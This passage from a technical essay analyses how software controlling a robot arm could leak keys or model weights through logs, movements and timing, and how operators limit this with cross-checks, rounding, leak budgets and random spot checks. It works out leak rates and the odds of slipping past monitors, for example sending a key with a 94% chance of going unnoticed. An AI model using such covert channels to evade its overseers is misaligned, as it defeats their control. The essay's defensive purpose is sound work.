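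Electronics also give off stray radio waves. In *Reconstructing Robot Operations via Radio-Frequency Side-Channel* (2022), a program identified a robot's movements from these emissions with at least 96% accuracy, and their speed and distance with similar accuracy. An operator who relies on keeping the robot out of sight therefore also has to shield the hall against radio waves.

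## What a leftover rate means for different secrets

The rate of hidden data an operator can tolerate depends on how big the secret is and how long it stays valuable. Three rates from the earlier calculations cover the range. The invented arm's log can hide 2,970 bits a second if the checker accepts anything within the tolerance band, and 60 if it also rounds the angles to 0.3 degree with randomly shifted boundaries. Chang and colleagues' four real robots together sent 0.8 bits a second through their movements.

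| Secret | At 2,970 bits per second | At 60 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit signal, such as "start now" | 0.01 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 1.25 seconds |
| 256-bit key | 0.09 seconds | 4.3 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Robot policy with 7 billion parameters (14 gigabytes) | 14 months | 59 years | 4,400 years |
| 1-terabyte model | 85 years | 4,200 years | 317,000 years |

Cross-checking therefore protects well against bulk theft but poorly against the theft of small secrets. Even at the lowest rate, sending a key takes just over five minutes. A real sender would need somewhat longer, because a message that long would need error correction. One robot alone, at 0.2 bits a second, would take at least 21 minutes.

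Cross-checking is only part of what stops bulk theft. The arm's log is so small that leaking a terabyte through it would take 21 years even if nobody checked anything. But the noise in the one-megapixel camera's uncompressed footage has room for 60 million bits a second, enough to leak a terabyte in 37 hours, unless the recorder sends out its own copy of the footage.

### How long a secret has to last

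A thief can compress a model before sending it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) replaced groups of weights with the nearest entries from a short codebook, then trained the compressed model further to recover lost accuracy. A thief can do this extra training, so the compression can go further than the kind companies use to run models cheaply. A model with 1.5 billion parameters shrank from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model had much less retraining, and its score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3 bits per parameter. The paper suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter, but that estimate is based on the error in the weights, and nobody tested whether the compressed model still worked.

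At 3 bits per parameter, the robot policy in the table would take 82 days to leak at 2,970 bits a second and 11 years at 60. Brown and colleagues estimate a thief's chance of finishing unnoticed as

$$(1-p)^T,$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection per day and $T$ the number of days. With their illustrative value of 0.1% a day, the thief would succeed in 92% of cases at the higher rate and in 2% at the lower one. The 0.1% is little more than a guess, but the comparison explains why reducing the rate from 2,970 to 60 is worth the trouble for a model and nearly worthless for a key. Rinberg and colleagues add that a model stolen over months or years may no longer be valuable when the last piece arrives.

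The usual answer to leaks of small secrets is to keep the secrets out of the robot's reach or change them often. Keeping them out of reach works well for keys, because a separate security chip can sign or decrypt data on request without revealing its key. The robot could still leak whatever the chip decrypts for it.

Changing keys works only if the leak is slow. Replacing a key every day doesn't help if the channel can leak a whole key in five minutes. With a slower leak, an encryption key can still be secure after part of it gets out. If 128 bits of a 256-bit key leak, $2^{128}$ possibilities remain, which is far too many to try. The operator therefore has to replace the key before about half of it could have leaked. Some signature keys are weaker than this once half their bits are known.

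Neither remedy helps with the hall's floor plan, which the robot has to see to work, or with a one-bit signal that the AI itself creates. Delaying the log by a day can make some of these signals useless, for example one that means "start now".

### What scrutiny of the residual can mean

Cross-checking seems to reduce what people need to scrutinise to the residual and the robot's movements, which can also carry messages. However, nobody can find an encrypted message by reading the residual.

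Designers of military computers faced this problem decades ago. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the United States' National Computer Security Center, Gligor (1993) explains that inspectors generally cannot tell what leaked from records of a covert channel's use, because the sender can encrypt it first. They cannot distinguish a message from noise either, and can safely classify a pattern as noise only if it is an unbroken run of zeros or ones.

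Scrutiny therefore requires asking, for each part of the residual, who outside needs it, how precisely and how soon. The operator can then drop, round, delay or replace that part. Each stage of Metere's monitor for software agents can similarly pass, rewrite, delay or cancel a message. For the arm, the decisions might look like this.

| Part of the log | Who needs it outside | Treatment | Room left for hidden data |
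|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | Engineers studying the arm's movements | Replace with the cameras' angles | None in the values |
| Written reason for each decision | Nobody, unless there is an accident | Drop, and keep the original in the hall | None |
| Battery level | Maintenance planners | Round to steps of 10%, once an hour | 3.5 bits an hour |
| Sensor faults | Whoever orders spare parts | Delay until midnight, and name at most one joint | 2.8 bits a day |

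The written reasons deserve the most suspicion. Brown and colleagues use a figure of up to 5 hidden bits per word for ordinary text, so one 40-word explanation could carry 200 bits, which is most of a key. If investigators want some explanation sent out, a code from a fixed list of 16 reasons would carry at most 4 bits.

### A ledger for the invented arm

After treating each part of the log, an operator still needs to know the total rate at which data can be sent. The table below gives the rate for each way of sending data, in bits per second. The middle column assumes only that the checker compares angles with the record. The last column adds four measures: rounding with random boundaries, a fixed sending schedule, a fixed order for the boxes with at most one refusal per tray, and a log that shows only movements slower than 0.5 hertz.

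| Channel | Comparison only | With the four measures |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 2,970 | 60 |
| Timing, order and omissions | 1,760 | 0 |
| Task choices | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Small movements | 120 | 22 |
| Total | 4,850 | 82 |

None of these figures was measured. The values line depends on an assumed level of sensor noise, which a real operator would have to measure on a test bench. The zero for timing assumes that the gateway works as designed, which has not yet been tested. The task line counts only the permitted orderings of the boxes in a tray, at one tray every two minutes. It leaves out box orientation, and a free choice among four orientations for each box would add 0.17 bits a second.

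The movement line in the ledger is a calculated limit for a very faint wobble. The rate measured on real robots was 0.2 bits a second per robot, about a hundredth of the reduced limit. An operator who entered the measured rate instead would be assuming that nobody will build a better transmitter.

The rates add because the sender's choices multiply. If a reading can take 31 values and leave at any of 100 moments, there are 3,100 combinations, and

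$$\log_2(31 \times 100) = \log_2 31 + \log_2 100 = 4.95 + 6.64 = 11.6 \text{ bits}.$$

If the choices interfere with each other, the true total is lower than the sum, so the sum errs on the safe side. For example, a reading that the software leaves out cannot also carry a hidden value. Gligor also recommends summing the rates of channels that a sender can use in parallel, although the American security criteria of the time did not require it. This applies to robots too, since twenty arms that report to one reader could together send 1,640 bits a second even with all four measures.

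At 82 bits a second, a key leaks in about three seconds. The ledger is mainly useful for deciding what to fix next. Sending the cameras' angles instead of the robot's removes 60 bits a second, and withholding the trajectories removes another 22. If the outside world learns only which box the arm refused, if any, 0.03 bits a second remain and the key takes about two and a half hours to leak.

Official thresholds are a poor substitute for this calculation. The American criteria recommended eliminating channels above 0.1 bits a second where possible, reducing those that couldn't be eliminated to 1 bit a second or less, and ignoring anything below 0.1. But a channel of 0.1 bits a second would leak a 256-bit key in 43 minutes, and Gligor concedes that no specific policy justified the thresholds.

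### A leak budget for each destination

Unlike a ledger, which records how much could leak, a budget enforces a limit. Metere's monitor keeps a separate budget of hidden bits for every destination an agent sends messages to. Each budget refills at a set rate, and the monitor subtracts its estimate of the most bits each message could hide. For example, a block of $n$ characters in base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, can hide up to $6n$ bits. When a budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. It also limits the number of budgets it tracks, so that an attacker cannot exhaust its memory by inventing destinations.

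If the bucket holds at most $B$ bits and refills at $r$ bits an hour, the most that can leave in $t$ hours is

$$B + rt.$$

Suppose the arm's bucket holds 100 bits and refills at 4 bits an hour. If the bucket starts full, 196 bits can leak on the first day, 100 from the initial supply and 96 from refilling. That would leave only 60 bits of a 256-bit key unknown, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try every possibility. If the operator changes the key every six hours, at most 124 bits of any one key can leak, and at least 132 remain unknown.

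Such a budget is far too small for a live log. At 82 bits a second, the bucket would be empty in just over a second. The budget would suit a short daily report, such as three diagnostic numbers for each of the six joints at 5 bits each, or 90 bits in total. Separate budgets add up if the same accomplice can read what the robot sends to the technicians and to the supervisor, so the operator also needs an overall limit.

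There is little evidence that budgets work. Metere, whose company makes the monitor, tested it against fifteen working methods of hiding data in text, images and sound. With every defence switched on, fourteen delivered nothing. The fifteenth, which varies the average brightness of successive pictures, could still deliver up to 3 bits per picture. But these tests measured how well the monitor destroys known kinds of hidden message. Metere reports no separate test of the budget, which matters most against unforeseen methods. The budget's limit also depends on the monitor's estimates. If the monitor counts 5 bits for a message that hides 50, the budget allows ten times as much hidden data as intended.

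### Spot checks

Comparing angles with the record is cheap enough to do for every reading. Rerunning the policy's neural network costs more, so an operator might check only a random sample of its decisions. If the checker picks each decision with probability $f$ and the software has altered $m$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^m.$$

With $f$ at 1% and 300 altered decisions, this is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%.

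That figure holds only if every check is reliable. If a check recognises an altered decision only half the time, the chance falls to 78%. The sample must also stay secret until the robot can no longer change anything, so the safest procedure is to record a hash of each decision before drawing the sample.

Spot checks, like the method as a whole, protect small secrets less well than large ones. Suppose each altered decision carries 48 bits, as six 8-bit commands could. Sending a key then takes only six altered decisions, and the software has a 94% chance of doing it unnoticed. Sending the 14-gigabyte policy would take over two billion, and the checker would almost certainly catch one within the first thousand. Rinberg and colleagues note that random checks deter an attacker only if the consequences of being caught are serious enough and the attacker cannot get everything out in a single action.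 Both conditions may fail for an AI trying to send a single password, so for small secrets the operator has to check everything before it leaves.

### False alarms, computing and cameras

Rare cheating is hard to pick out among false alarms. A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day, so a 1% sample contains 8,640. If the robot's decisions had the two false-alarm rates that Rinberg and colleagues give for tokens, the operator would get 86 false alarms a day at one in 100, or about one a day at one in 10,000. The 300 altered decisions would add three genuine alarms, so at the higher rate only one alarm in 30 would be real.

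Requiring many mismatches before acting solves this but needs far more checks. When 1% of messages are altered, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that 460 random checks find at least one altered message with 99% confidence, but finding at least 100 takes 12,460. They suggest responding to an alarm first by reducing the suspect's sending rate, then by isolating the machine and having a person review the case. For a robot, holding back the log is a sensible first step because it does little harm if the alarm is false.

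Metere deals with false alarms by introducing the defences in stages. Changes that lose nothing, such as removing invisible characters, apply from the first day. Stages that might damage legitimate messages only record what they would have done, until the operator knows what normal traffic looks like. In this mode, the monitor detected all the tested text channels that relied on spacing, punctuation, synonyms or base64, but let them all through intact. It reduced hidden data across the text channels by an average of 60%, compared with 100% when every stage was active.

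Rechecking a language model's answer takes less work than writing it, so checking 1% of the traffic adds only about 0.2% to 0.3% to the total computing. Rechecking a robot policy's decision may take as much work as making it, but one checking computer as fast as the robot's own could still sample 1% of the decisions of 100 robots. Interfering with timing adds more overhead. Gligor cites an experiment in which blurring the clock available to programs on a VAX computer slowed the system by 5% to 6%. For the AI-cluster gateway, Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour.

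The cameras also raise a privacy problem, because they film everyone who works in the hall. Four ceiling cameras at 5 million bits a second each would record 216 gigabytes a day. The checker needs only the joint angles, about 130 megabytes a day, so the operator could delete the footage as soon as software has extracted them. But then nobody could go back to the footage to settle a disputed alarm.

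One compromise would be to adapt the arrangement for AI clusters, in which the auditor never sees the data directly. The hall's footage could stay in a sealed store, where software compares it with the log and a person sees only the seconds around an alarm. If a reviewer saw ten seconds of footage per alarm, one false alarm a day would expose ten seconds of the workers' day, and 86 would expose more than 14 minutes.
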